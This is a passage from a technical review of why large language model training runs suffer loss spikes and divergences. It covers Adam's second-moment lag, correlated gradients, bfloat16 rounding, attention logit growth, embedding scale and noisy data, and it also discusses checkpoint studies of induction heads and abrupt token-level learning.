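Suppose a weight's gradient has been steady and suddenly grows tenfold. Ignoring momentum, the next update grows by a factor of

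$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{\beta_2 + 100(1-\beta_2)}}$$

The factor is 9.5 with β₂ = 0.999 and 4.1 with β₂ = 0.95. It can't exceed 32 in the first case or 4.5 in the second, however large the jump in the gradient.

Bai and colleagues tested this explanation by running Adam on simple quadratic losses at several learning rates. The ratio η/√v reached nearly the same value just before each spike, as expected if a fixed stability limit causes the spikes. They also tested the effect of β₂ in a language model with 187 million parameters, and caution that the causes of spikes are hard to separate at large scale.

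The most detailed measurements come from models that match images with captions. Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, computed

$$\mathrm{RMS}_t = \sqrt{\mathrm{mean}\left(\frac{g_t^2}{v_t}\right)}$$

separately for different layers. The value is about 1 when v is up to date and much larger when v is too small for the current gradients. Of 30 loss spikes, 28 came one to eight steps after a jump in this ratio, compared with a 1% probability of a loss spike falling in that window by chance. The warning appeared only in the layer that turns patches of the image into vectors, which is the counterpart of a language model's embedding. GLM-130B's engineers also traced their gradient spikes to the embedding.

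Lowering β₂ removed the spikes, but lowering it too far slowed learning. Dividing the learning rate by this ratio whenever the ratio exceeded 1 also removed the spikes and gave better accuracy than gradient clipping. Both results support the theory because each remedy acts directly on the mismatch between v and the gradients.

Shazeer and Stern described the problem of a stale second-moment estimate in *Adafactor* (2018), after seeing that a high β₂ made a translation model unstable when they trained it without warm-up. They acknowledged that the instability might be causing the large updates, rather than resulting from them. Limiting the updates stopped the instability, which makes their explanation more likely, but it could also stabilize a run that was unstable for some other reason.

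The lag accounts well for the spikes at batch-size increases in *COPUS*, but the paper's loss curves also spike during steady training, when no such increase had made v stale.

### Why a lower β₂ hasn't ended spikes

A slow second-moment estimate is probably not the only cause of loss spikes, because they also occurred with β₂ = 0.95, which should have largely fixed that problem. *K2-Horizon* used this value in all six models, together with gradient clipping at 1.0, and still recorded hundreds of spikes. K2-65B and Ling also spiked with β₂ = 0.95. Meta's engineers lowered β₂ from 0.98 to 0.95 during OPT's run 11, but the training problems continued.

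One explanation is that 0.95 is still too high. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, trained six small models, including three transformers, with many combinations of β₁ and β₂ and recorded which ones produced repeated large spikes. The boundary depended on both settings. For a transformer trained on division in modular arithmetic, spikes stopped at roughly

$$1-\beta_2 = 2.21\,(1-\beta_1)^{0.92}$$

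With the usual β₁ = 0.9, this means that β₂ has to be below about 0.73.

On a one-weight quadratic loss, the corresponding boundary is about 0.987, so the simplest version of the theory implies that 0.95 is safe. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the loss, which is quadratic only in a very narrow region around a minimum and rises much more steeply outside it. In the modular-division model, a typical update was about as wide as that region, so Adam's updates repeatedly reached the steep part.

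That shape arises when a model is extremely confident in the right answers. A small model can become that confident on modular division, but a large language model can't on ordinary text, because the next word is often uncertain. The loss of K2-Horizon's largest model was still around 0.9 nats per token. The 0.73 figure is therefore a poor guide for large runs, though the dependence on β₁ may still hold.

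### Gradients that agree for too long

In *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, Molybog and colleagues, who worked with Meta's large runs, proposed a different fault in Adam, which concerns whether a weight's gradients agree from one step to the next.

Before scaling by the learning rate, a weight's update is r = m/√v. If the weight's successive gradients are independent noise around zero, they mostly cancel in m, and the values of r form a single peak around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23 when β₁ = 0.9. If the gradients keep the same sign and size, m equals the gradient and √v equals its absolute value. The distribution of r then splits into two peaks, at 1 and −1, and each affected weight moves by the full learning rate at every step. For a billion weights and η = 0.0001, the length of the whole update rises from about 0.7 to 3.2.

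The proposed sequence runs from a stall to an explosion and then a possible recovery:

1. The gradients in some layers, such as the embedding, become so small that ε dominates the denominator √v + ε. Those weights almost stop moving.
2. Because the weights barely change and the batches are large, their gradients become strongly correlated over time.
3. When the gradients grow again, many of these weights start moving by nearly the full learning rate at once. The combined update is large but has little to do with the direction that would reduce the loss, which explodes.
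4. The explosion produces large, varied gradients. These break the correlation, r returns to a single peak, and the run may recover.

With ε = 10⁻⁸, a steady gradient of 10⁻⁹ gives an update of 0.09η, and a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ gives 0.91η. A weight's updates can therefore grow tenfold, to nearly their full size, while its gradient is still tiny.

Larger batches make successive gradients more correlated, because averaging over more text reduces the noise in each gradient but leaves the signal they share. If signal and noise have equal variance, the correlation is 0.5. Quadrupling the batch size cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the correlation to 0.8. The theory therefore implies that very large batches, though usually considered helpful, can make a run less stable.

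The same theory would explain why skipping batches stops the spikes only temporarily, since the layers are still stalled and another batch can make them start updating again.

The evidence comes from training runs of models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters. Gradients were approximately independent over time in the runs that trained stably, but could lose this independence during periods of instability. For the 546-billion-parameter model, Molybog and colleagues examined the gradient norm and perplexity around two spikes.

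These observations come from real runs at a scale that few other studies reach, but the researchers didn't test whether the spikes disappear when the correlation is removed. To check the role of ε, they recalculated recorded updates in the embedding as if ε were zero. *Replaying the Same Gradients at a Different ε* (2026) points out that they never compared this calculation with a real run at that setting. In such a run, the weights would take a different path and produce different gradients.

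### Spikes from ordinary noise

In *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, Tian and Paquette (2026) argue that random variation between batches can cause spikes even if the curvature never changes. They study linear regression, where the loss is exactly quadratic.

Each batch pushes the weights in a slightly random direction, and these pushes accumulate into a random walk. If the loss depends about equally on a thousand independent directions, chance movements largely cancel, and the loss contributed by the random walk varies by only about 4% around its average, compared with about 140% if one direction dominates. In that case, the loss spikes whenever the random walk moves far along the dominant direction.

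In the simulations, the size of the i-th input fell as i^(−α). With α = 0.3, raising the learning rate eventually made the loss diverge, without spikes. With α = 0.9, where a few inputs dominate, the loss spiked at learning rates just below those that made it diverge. This happened with plain stochastic gradient descent as well as Adam, so these spikes can occur without a lagging second-moment estimate.

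The stability limit also changes for small batches. The learning rate has to stay below both 2 divided by the sharpness (the largest curvature) and 2B/Σλ, where B is the batch size and Σλ is the sum of all the curvatures. If B is 1, the sharpness is 10 and the sum is 100, these limits are 0.2 and 0.02. Tian and Paquette conclude that the sharpness alone has little to do with spikes. Language models are trained on large batches, but Tian and Paquette estimate that the noise in a 1.3-billion-parameter model is comparable to that of a regression model with a batch size of about 1.

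That model had no loss spikes when trained with β₂ = 0.95, but it did with β₂ = 0.999. Two runs with β₂ = 0.999 and the same data order, but different random initial weights, had small fluctuations at the same steps but spiked at different ones. This agrees with PaLM's replay test.

Their simulation, started from saved checkpoints, was bumpy for the two spiky runs and smoother for the stable one, but only one of the spiky runs actually spiked in the next thousand steps. When the researchers measured how individual layers contributed to the real change in loss, they found effects about twenty times larger than the quadratic part. Their model can't produce effects like these. The simulation is more convincing as a sign that a setting is risky than as an explanation of a particular spike.

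### How to tell the theories apart

The theories imply different behavior in the affected weights:

| Theory | Before the spike | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging second-moment estimate | v decays, then successive gradients reverse direction and outgrow it | A spike while v matches the squared gradients in every layer |
| Correlated gradients | Successive gradients agree, and updates gather near +η and −η | A spike while updates keep a single peak around zero |
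| Heavy-tailed noise | No fixed sequence, but a few directions dominate the loss | Spikes when no small group of directions dominates |

The most useful difference between the two theories is probably the direction of successive gradients. Fong and Yang observed successive gradients reversing direction in several kinds of network, including the language model GPT-2 medium, and their analysis implies that this happens when Adam is at its stability limit. Molybog and colleagues' theory requires successive gradients to point in similar directions. Both could happen in one spike, with the gradients aligned during the stall and reversing once the weights overshoot, so a team would need to compare successive gradients in each layer and log the result at every step.

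Existing logs rule out a few simple versions of these theories. Near step 199,538 of K2-Horizon's run, five of the six attempts that got that far spiked, all within a range of five steps. The team had been resuming from step 199,500. With β₂ = 0.95, the second-moment estimate saved at that checkpoint would keep only 14% of its weight after 38 steps, so a stale estimate in the checkpoint is unlikely to explain the repeated spikes, although the estimate could have gone stale again on the way. After the deeper rollback, the run passed this stretch without a spike, including in four later resumes from a new checkpoint at step 199,500, which suggests that the weights mattered.

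The trouble returned near step 200,520, and the team resumed the run more than forty times from the checkpoint at step 200,500 before going back to step 200,000. Noise is compatible with both episodes if the replays used the same batches, because the noise would then be nearly the same each time.

Half of the largest model's spikes in phase 1 lasted four steps or fewer, which is consistent with an estimate that adapts within about 20 steps. In one discarded stretch, though, the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 nats and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. A lag in the estimate might have started this one, but it can't easily explain the spike's length.

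### Why the cause in large runs remains disputed

More than one theory can explain why the usual remedies work. A lower learning rate makes overshooting less likely, shrinks correlated updates and reduces the random walk, so its success doesn't identify the cause. Even the effect of changing β₂ has more than one possible explanation. Bai and colleagues attribute it to the lag, but Tian and Paquette found that β₂ also changes how the curvature is distributed across directions.

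Teams also rarely log the layer-by-layer quantities that the theories are about, and nobody can afford to train a 500-billion-parameter model repeatedly, removing one suspected cause each time.

Loss spikes may have more than one cause. Rounding error in the output layer can destabilize some models, and Tang and colleagues list another possible cause in models that combine normalization with weight decay. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* treats as an open problem whether spikes in large runs come from catapults, from crossing a stability limit, or from escaping one low region of the loss into another.

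### Spikes without a new mechanism

None of these theories requires a mechanistic change. In the two-weight example, the model's output depends only on the product of the weights, which is 1 at every minimum, so after a catapult from near one minimum to another, the weights are different but the model still computes essentially the same function. The lagging estimate can cause a spike in a model with a single weight. Tian and Paquette's regression model can't form a new mechanism, because its features are fixed and it learns only how much weight to give each one.

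In Molybog and colleagues' theory, a spike starts in layers that have almost stopped learning, and the very large update that results has little to do with reducing the loss. Such an update seems more likely to damage a mechanism the model has already learned than to build a useful new one. Some researchers argue that spikes help a model learn features, but that would be an effect of the spike and doesn't show that the formation of a new mechanism causes it.

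The formation of a new mechanism inside the model could still trigger a spike. If weights that have had tiny gradients for a long time suddenly become useful, their gradients may grow much faster than v, Adam's running average of squared gradients. The size of the spike would then depend heavily on β₂ and the learning rate, and an important mechanism could form without a spike if Adam adapted quickly enough. Researchers could test this by training the same small model with β₂ = 0.999 and β₂ = 0.95 and checking when induction heads form in each run. If the heads form in both runs but the loss spikes in only one, the spike isn't necessary for them to form.

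## Controlled experiments on the causes of spikes

Researchers can train small models dozens of times, changing one thing each time. These models rarely fail at normal settings, so many experiments use very high learning rates. Several reach 0.1 or more, over 600 times K2-V2's peak.

### Attention logits that grow too large

Wortsman and colleagues trained small transformers at seven peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and reproduced two failures that teams had seen in much larger models. Both failures are slow divergences, so the results don't directly apply to spikes that rise quickly and recover.

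One of the failures starts in the attention heads. The attention logit between positions i and j is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where q is the query, k is the key and d_h is the number of entries in each. The weights enter twice, once through the query and once through the key, so doubling both weight matrices quadruples every logit. As the logits grow, the softmax becomes more extreme, until the head in effect reads from a single position.

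Query-key normalization applies layer normalization (LN) to both vectors first:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{LN}(q_i) \cdot \mathrm{LN}(k_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Like the close variant that Marin used, this normalization keeps the length of the vectors roughly constant, so growing weight matrices no longer raise the logits. Models trained without it diverged at high learning rates, and larger models diverged at lower learning rates than smaller ones did. A model with 1.2 billion parameters that used the normalization trained well even at a learning rate of 0.3.

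Wortsman and colleagues tested whether large logits are harmful in themselves or only a symptom of another fault by forcing the largest logit in a 10-million-parameter model to chosen values. The loss got worse at around 1,000. At 10,000, the model predicted text worse than a version with no attention or feed-forward layers, so large logits do harm by themselves.

In their experiments, every run whose largest attention logit exceeded 10,000 at step 2,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to the way this logit grew with model size and used it to predict that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold at a learning rate of 0.01. They then trained that model, and it diverged. Few explanations of training instability have passed a test like this. The trend also suggests that a large enough model could diverge at an ordinary learning rate.

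### Output logits and rounding error

The other failure affects the output logits and comes near the end of training. In a model with 2.4 million parameters, the logits became very negative. The PaLM team had seen output logits drift in this way and introduced a penalty called the z-loss. If y_j is the output logit for token j, the training program minimizes

$$L + 10^{-4}\,(\ln Z)^2 \qquad \text{with} \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{y_j}$$

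If ln Z drifts to −100, the penalty is 1 nat. The model can keep the penalty small without changing its predicted probabilities by adding the same constant to every logit, which shifts ln Z by that constant. When Wortsman and colleagues trained without weight decay, they found the failure at every size they tested, and the z-loss fixed it.

Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the predictions in exact arithmetic. Chen and colleagues attribute the harm from the drift to rounding, since bfloat16 loses small differences between large logits. For example, if logits of 0 and 1 are shifted down by 1,025, both round to −1,024, and their probabilities change from 0.27 and 0.73 to 0.5 each. If the second token is correct, its loss rises from 0.31 to 0.69 nats.

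The drift comes from Adam. The gradient with respect to each output logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one, so the gradients over the vocabulary sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average of the output layer's token vectors unchanged. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, so the updates no longer sum to zero. If the gradients for three tokens' weights are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.5 at every step, Adam moves each weight by about the full learning rate, two down and one up, and their average falls by about a third of the learning rate per step.

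To test the role of rounding, Chen and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens and changed only the precision of the output layer. A run failed if, in the second half of training, the evaluation loss was at least 0.01 above its best value three times in a row. The table gives the number of failures:

| Output layer | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
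| float32 | not run | not run | not run | not run | 0 of 5 |
| bfloat16 arithmetic, float32 weights | not run | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| bfloat16 throughout | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The first two rows give the most informative comparison because both settings store the weights in float32. The third setting also stores the weights and Adam's averages in bfloat16, which could harm training in other ways.

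The logits grew in the float32 runs too, but those runs stayed stable. Runs in bfloat16 also stayed stable when either the z-loss or subtracting the average token vector after each step kept the logits from drifting. The runs therefore failed only when the logits drifted and the arithmetic was in bfloat16.

Chen and colleagues also measured the rounding error by recomputing the logits in float32 and comparing them with the original values. The error grew by orders of magnitude before each failure, so a team could use it as an early warning.

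One result fits their explanation less well. Standard software can also round away part of the gradient when the model is very confident. With corrected software, none of the five runs that used bfloat16 arithmetic and float32 weights failed within 16 billion tokens, even though the rounding error in the logits kept growing. All five runs that used bfloat16 throughout still failed, but later. This suggests that rounding in the gradient probably contributes to the failures as well.

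The researchers propose training the output layer with stochastic gradient descent and momentum, and the rest of the model with AdamW. This kept models with 162 and 404 million parameters stable across learning rates from 0.1 to 0.3, while AdamW alone, the z-loss and centering each failed at the higher rates. This result is weaker evidence about the cause than the result of changing the precision, because switching optimizers affects much more than the drift.

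The experiments used small batches and no weight decay, partly because this makes the failure happen sooner. Training was long, at 570 tokens per parameter, but SmolLM3 was trained on about 3,700 per parameter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not fully transfer to spikes in larger models trained with normal settings.

### Rounding in attention and in 8-bit formats

Rounding can make attention logits grow too. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) examines FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention quickly. For each position, the gradients of the attention logits should sum to zero, so that whatever the keys have in common cancels out of the query gradients. Rounding in bfloat16 keeps the sum from being exactly zero, and in the affected layers the resulting errors in the query gradients were larger than the gradients themselves.

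After 33.6 billion tokens, a typical attention score in those layers was 40,000 to 50,000, compared with less than 10 in the same model trained with accurate gradients. Training was stable even though the gradients were inaccurate, so a loss monitor can miss a large change in a model's attention caused by a numerical fault.

Anand and Su (2025), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, tested even coarser number formats. In these formats, a block of values (32, for example) shares one scale factor, and each value has 8 bits or fewer. Across nearly a thousand language models, every combination of formats eventually led to instability, especially in larger models trained for longer. In nearly all the models, the gradient norm grew uncontrollably before the loss spiked.

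One experiment isolated the effect of the number format in a small network without attention, using the same initial weights and the same batches in the same order. The float32 version was stable, but an 8-bit version consistently failed around step 5,100. Switching everything to float32 at step 4,500 prevented the failure. Switching at step 5,080 only delayed it, presumably because the weights were already damaged. So if a team raises the precision just before a spike and the spike still occurs, rounding may still be the cause.

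Part of the problem was in the learned multipliers of the normalization layers, which cluster near 1. If all the multipliers in a block lie between 0.9 and 0.99, the 8-bit format turns them all into 0.875. But adjusting the shared scale to avoid this barely improved stability, so this effect can't be the whole explanation.

### Fast spikes in models without learned multipliers

Chen and colleagues also produced fast spikes, using models whose normalization layers had no learned multipliers. They trained five pairs of models that differed only in whether they had the multipliers. All five models without them spiked, while the others trained smoothly. Many current language models already have learned multipliers, so their absence can't explain spikes in those models.

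A few tokens accounted for most of the height of these spikes. Leaving out the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses was enough to remove the major spikes, but it made the model learn less well. If 0.2% of tokens have a loss of 100 nats each, they add 0.2 nats to the average loss.

The largest loss, 610 nats, occurred when the model had to complete the word "Commandery" and put nearly all its probability on a wrong ending. Replacing "Command" with a comma cut the loss on the same target to 12.7 nats. A jump in the average loss can therefore come from extreme errors on a small share of the text, without the model becoming worse at everything.

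### The scale of the embedding

The BLOOM and GLM-130B teams both changed how they treated the embedding to make training more stable. In *Spike No More*, Takase, Kiyono and colleagues (2023) derived a reason the embedding might matter. They assume that sudden growth in the gradient causes loss spikes, and ask what keeps the gradient small.

In a standard transformer, each feed-forward sub-layer normalizes its input x, processes it and adds the result back to x. Normalization divides by the standard deviation of x, written σ below, so on the way back it multiplies the gradient by about 1/σ. The gradient can therefore grow in passing back through the sub-layer by a factor of at most about

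$$1 + \frac{\sigma_1 \sigma_2}{\sigma}\left(\sqrt{d}+\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{ff}}}\right)^2$$

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the sub-layer's two weight matrices, and d and d_ff are its outer and inner widths. Keeping the factor small requires small sub-layer weights and a large σ. A widely used way of setting the initial weights satisfies the first condition but also makes the embedding tiny, with a standard deviation of √(2/(5d)).

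For a 24-layer model with d = 4,096 and d_ff four times as large, the embedding's standard deviation starts at about 0.01, and the limit in the first layer is about 54. Multiplying the embedding by √d, or 64, raises its standard deviation to 0.63 and lowers the limit to about 1.8.

Takase and colleagues compared four versions of models with 350 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Lower perplexity is better.

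| Version | Loss spikes | Perplexity on WikiText, 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 22.58 |
| Smaller embedding gradient, as in GLM-130B | Yes | 22.00 |
| Layer normalization after the embedding, as in BLOOM | No | 21.29 |
| Embedding multiplied by √d | No | 21.29 |

GLM-130B's method, which reduces the embedding gradient by a constant factor, did not prevent spikes. This is expected if Adam largely cancels such a reduction. Multiplying the embedding by √d prevented spikes as well as BLOOM's extra normalization did.

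At 13 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.0003, the standard model's loss began to rise after about 10,000 steps, while the version with the scaled embedding kept improving. At a learning rate of 0.0001, both trained about equally well. This experiment is more relevant to large runs than most of the others because it used ordinary learning rates.

The derivation fits early failures better than late ones, because it describes the weights at the start of training. GLM-130B's three divergences came late in its run. Huang and colleagues tested the same remedies in the first 1,000 steps of a 60-million-parameter model and found that scaled and normalized embeddings greatly reduced the number of gradient spikes but didn't eliminate them. Takase and colleagues recommend combining their conditions with other measures, such as the z-loss.

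### Random noise in the training data

Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, added random tokens to clean text. They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, using 20 random seeds for each configuration. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps, which excludes spikes that recover quickly. None of the runs on clean data diverged.

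Noise did cause divergence, but its type and amount mattered:

- Noise drawn from only five different tokens was the most harmful, and which five hardly mattered. An earlier study had found no divergence, but it drew the noise from the whole vocabulary.
- Inserting random tokens between the real ones did more harm than overwriting real tokens.
- In a 540-million-parameter model, no runs diverged when 30% of the tokens were noise, and all of them did at 70%.
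- Adding layers made models much more sensitive than making the layers wider. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 3 of 20 runs with only 5% noise.
- Mixture-of-experts models were about as sensitive as dense ones.

Attention logits also grew in the noisy runs, which Zhang and colleagues compared with runs on clean data at high learning rates. At step 1,000, divergences appeared in noisy configurations once the largest attention logit passed about 1,800, and in high-learning-rate configurations once it passed about 4,000. The noisy runs never reached 4,000, even when every one of them diverged. The researchers suggest using the two thresholds to tell which kind of failure a run has had.

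That diagnosis seems unreliable. A higher learning rate makes the weights and logits larger regardless of what causes the divergence. The thresholds also depend on when the logits are measured; Wortsman and colleagues found a threshold of 10,000 at step 2,000. And the test is of little use in a model with query-key normalization, which eliminated every divergence caused by noise, even at 70% noise. High learning rates and noise evidently both cause much of their instability through the attention logits.

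The noisy runs would also have been fairly close to instability without the noise. Their peak learning rate was 0.0185, and runs on clean data began to diverge somewhat above 0.03. Noise may matter less in a run that is further from instability.

The results are consistent with PaLM's replay test, which involved only a few batches, whereas Zhang and colleagues mixed in noise throughout training. Noise can slowly make a model fragile even if no single batch is enough to cause a spike. Still, in many configurations, some seeds diverged and others didn't.

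### A warning from one layer

In the image-text models that Wortsman and colleagues studied, a jump in update size in the first image layer came shortly before 28 of 30 loss spikes, but most of the jumps were false alarms. The largest model had 76 jumps and only 15 loss spikes, of which 14 followed a jump, so about four out of five jumps led to nothing. (The breakdown by model adds up to 27 of 30, one fewer than the headline figure.)

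In a middle layer of the network, jumps in update size preceded none of the loss spikes. The researchers also chose their thresholds to match what looked like spikes in these runs, so such jumps would probably be a less reliable warning in new runs.

Even so, a signal that is correct about one time in five is accurate enough to justify a minor response such as shrinking the update, and it is a much stronger signal than the whole model's gradient norm was in K2-Horizon.

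It isn't clear how well the warning would work in language models. The first image layer receives a gradient from every image, but a row of a language model's embedding receives one from the input text only when its token appears. The image-text models also trained without gradient clipping by default, and lowering β₂ removed their spikes in tests. Many large language model runs, however, have spiked despite using both gradient clipping and a lower β₂.

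### Which causes carry over to large runs

A small model trained at a learning rate of 0.1 may fail for a different reason from a large model trained at 0.0002, even if the loss curves look alike. Researchers also often remove other known causes in advance. Chen and colleagues, for example, used query-key normalization in every run to keep the attention logits from interfering. Experiments like this show that a fault can destabilize training, but not how often it does so in practice.

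The case is stronger when the same remedy also works in a large run with little else changed, as query-key normalization did for Marin. The explanations in the run reports differ a lot in how well they meet that standard:

| Explanation | Experimental support | Evidence from large runs |
|---|---|---|
| Growing attention logits | Strong, including a correct prediction at 4.8 billion parameters | Strong for Marin 32B; plausible for Kimi K2, whose team clipped the logits |
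| Embedding too small or poorly normalized | Good, up to 13 billion parameters | BigScience's 104B model became more stable with normalization, but still failed |
| Coarse number formats | Strong for the output layer and for 8-bit formats | Likely for OPT and the 104B model, but no team reran the same model in another format |
| Noisy data | Good for slow divergence, up to 5.2 billion parameters | A guess for the 104B model |
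| Outdated second-moment estimate | Good in image-text models | Unproven, since runs with a low β₂ still spike |
| Expert routing that amplifies outliers | No direct test in these experiments | A guess for DeepSeek-V4, though changing the routing helped |

There is partial support for the theory by Molybog and colleagues that some layers stall because their gradients fall below Adam's constant ε. When Wortsman and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3, its gradients shrank to about the size of ε, which made its updates very small. Lowering ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, and raising it to 10⁻⁶ made the loss diverge. The experiment confirms that a stall can happen and that ε affects stability, but it didn't test whether correlated gradients cause the explosion.

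PaLM's roughly 20 spikes are still unexplained. Unchecked drift in the output logits is an unlikely cause because the team trained with the z-loss, and the replay test makes it unlikely that bad batches alone caused the spikes. Growing attention logits may be the cause, but testing this would require measurements from inside the model around the spikes.

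## What checkpoint studies show about internal change and the loss

Researchers have measured the internals of many language models during training, but mostly not around loss spikes. They load saved checkpoints, test each one for a particular mechanism, and compare when the mechanism appears with the shape of the loss curve. The curve visibly bends at that time in a few cases, but in many others it stays smooth.

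### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

The best-documented case of an internal change that is visible in the loss is the formation of induction heads. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training and measured how much each model's predictions improved with more preceding text. Their in-context learning score is the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th. A model that uses the extra 450 tokens well predicts the 500th token much better than the 50th.

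Until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, the gap between the two losses was less than 0.15 nats. By 5 billion tokens it was roughly 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed between those two points.

At this time, the training loss falls more steeply for a while than it did before or does afterwards. Olsson and colleagues call this a bump, but the loss doesn't rise, so a monitor that looks for sudden rises would not detect it.

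The change is visible in the loss curve because it affects most of the text. If the gain grows with the logarithm of a token's position, from zero at token 50 to 0.25 nats at token 500, the average loss over a 512-token context falls by about 0.15 nats, which is a very large drop for a loss curve.

There is good evidence that induction heads cause the improvement in small models. An ordinary model with one layer can't form them, and its loss has no bump. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that each key k_j also contains some of the key before it:

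$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. In "The cat sat", the key for "sat" now contains some information about "cat", so a single head can match "cat" and attend to the token that came after it. With this change, one-layer models did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. Removing the induction heads from small trained models also took away much of their in-context learning.

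For large models, the evidence is mostly correlational, and some of it comes from only 15 checkpoints per model. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that a broader change could be responsible. For example, the model might learn to combine the work of different layers, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time.

Even during this change, the model improved on some tokens and got worse on others, which the average loss doesn't show. The researchers looked at the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, which repeats the name "Dursley" many times. The model got much better at completing "The Dursleys", but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" up to that point in the text.

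### Syntactic attention structure

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes another case of internal change visible in the loss, this time in masked language models. These models fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, so their loss differs from the next-token loss of the runs in earlier sections. Some of their attention heads come to connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject. This structure formed abruptly during a steep drop in the loss, and the model's scores on grammar tests improved afterwards.

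A team that relied on grammar tests to monitor training would have noticed the change late, while the loss dropped steeply at about the time the structure formed. But researchers can't identify the cause of a steep drop from the loss alone, so they had to measure attention to find out what the model had acquired.

How abruptly the structure forms also depends on the data. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) trained small masked models on fixed data sets of different sizes, saving a checkpoint every 500 steps for 15,000 steps. It measured how well attention picked out each word's grammatical parent. The abrupt change occurred only with the larger data sets, and the most common grammatical relations appeared at about the same data set size. So a mechanism that formed suddenly in one run won't necessarily form suddenly in another.

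### Logs and checkpoints that miss early changes

A bend in the loss is useful only if the team records the loss during the bend. In *What do loss curves for LLMs look like?*, Stella Biderman describes missing the early part of the curve for GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens. The first logged value came at step 300, which had seemed early enough, but with 3.1 million tokens per batch, the model had already trained on about 930 million tokens.

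Biderman was comparing the run with a well-known OpenAI plot in which the loss bends just before 100 million tokens and again just before 1 billion. The log began long after the first bend and included at most the end of the second.

Biderman suggests that induction heads may explain some of this early behavior, but they could have formed after the stretch missing from the log. In the models Olsson and colleagues studied, the window in which induction heads formed opened at 2.5 billion tokens. For GPT-NeoX, that window would be roughly steps 800 to 1,600, which the log did cover. It would still be easy to overlook because it would take up less than 1% of the width of a plot of the whole run.

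Checkpoints also have gaps between them. Most of the 2026 studies use Pythia, a family of models from EleutherAI, the research group behind GPT-NeoX. According to *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), Pythia has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at each power of two up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) found no attention-head structure beyond chance in two of the smaller Pythia models during the first 0.5 billion tokens of training. The structure then formed sharply between 1 and 4 billion tokens. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so this window runs from about step 500 to step 2,000 and contains only three public checkpoints. A mechanism that seems to appear suddenly in these models could therefore have taken several hundred steps to form.

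### Breakthroughs under a smooth curve

To find the abrupt gains that a smooth average hides, *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* first separates the loss by example.

That isn't always enough, because one example may depend on several skills that the model learns at different times. The method therefore also divides each example's change in loss among directions in weight space. Take a set of perpendicular directions b, each of length one. For a small update from θ_t to θ_{t+1}, the change in the loss on example x is approximately

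$$L(x;\theta_{t+1}) - L(x;\theta_t) \approx \sum_b \big(\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\cdot b\big)\,\big(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\big)$$

Movement along a direction b changes an example's loss by the slope of that loss along b times the distance the update moved the weights along b. Suppose an update moves the weights by 0.1 along each of two directions, and the slopes for one example are −3 and 2.5. The first direction lowers the loss by 0.3 nats and the second raises it by 0.25. The example's loss falls by only 0.05 nats, so even a loss curve for that single example would not show most of the change.

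Adding up the contributions along one direction over many updates gives a loss curve for that direction. Examples whose curves drop at the same time may depend on the same skill, and the direction shows where in the weights to look for it. In a model learning addition, one direction corresponded to carrying in the thousands place.

Addition is a good test because researchers know in advance which skills a problem requires. With ordinary text, they have to work out what a group of examples has in common, and the fact that the examples improve together only suggests that a mechanism exists. The method also needs a gradient for each example at many points in training, so it takes much more compute than logging the loss.

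Smooth averages seem to hide abrupt gains in much larger models too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens and tracked its loss on individual tokens in a fixed validation set. They described each token's loss with an S-shaped curve:

$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{after}} + \Delta_i\left[1-\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda_i(t-\tau_i)}}\right]$$

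Here t is the training step, τ_i is the time at which the model learns token i, Δ_i is the size of the gain, and λ_i sets how abrupt the gain is. The loss on a typical token stayed high, dropped over a short stretch and then leveled off. The model learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, so the sum of these drops was a smooth curve. The loss on a given token tended to drop at a similar time in runs with different random seeds.

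This is strong evidence that a smooth loss curve doesn't imply gradual learning, but weaker evidence about mechanisms, because a token's loss can drop when the model memorizes a phrase as well as when it learns a general rule. The S-shape also reduces each token's history to one main step, even if there were several.

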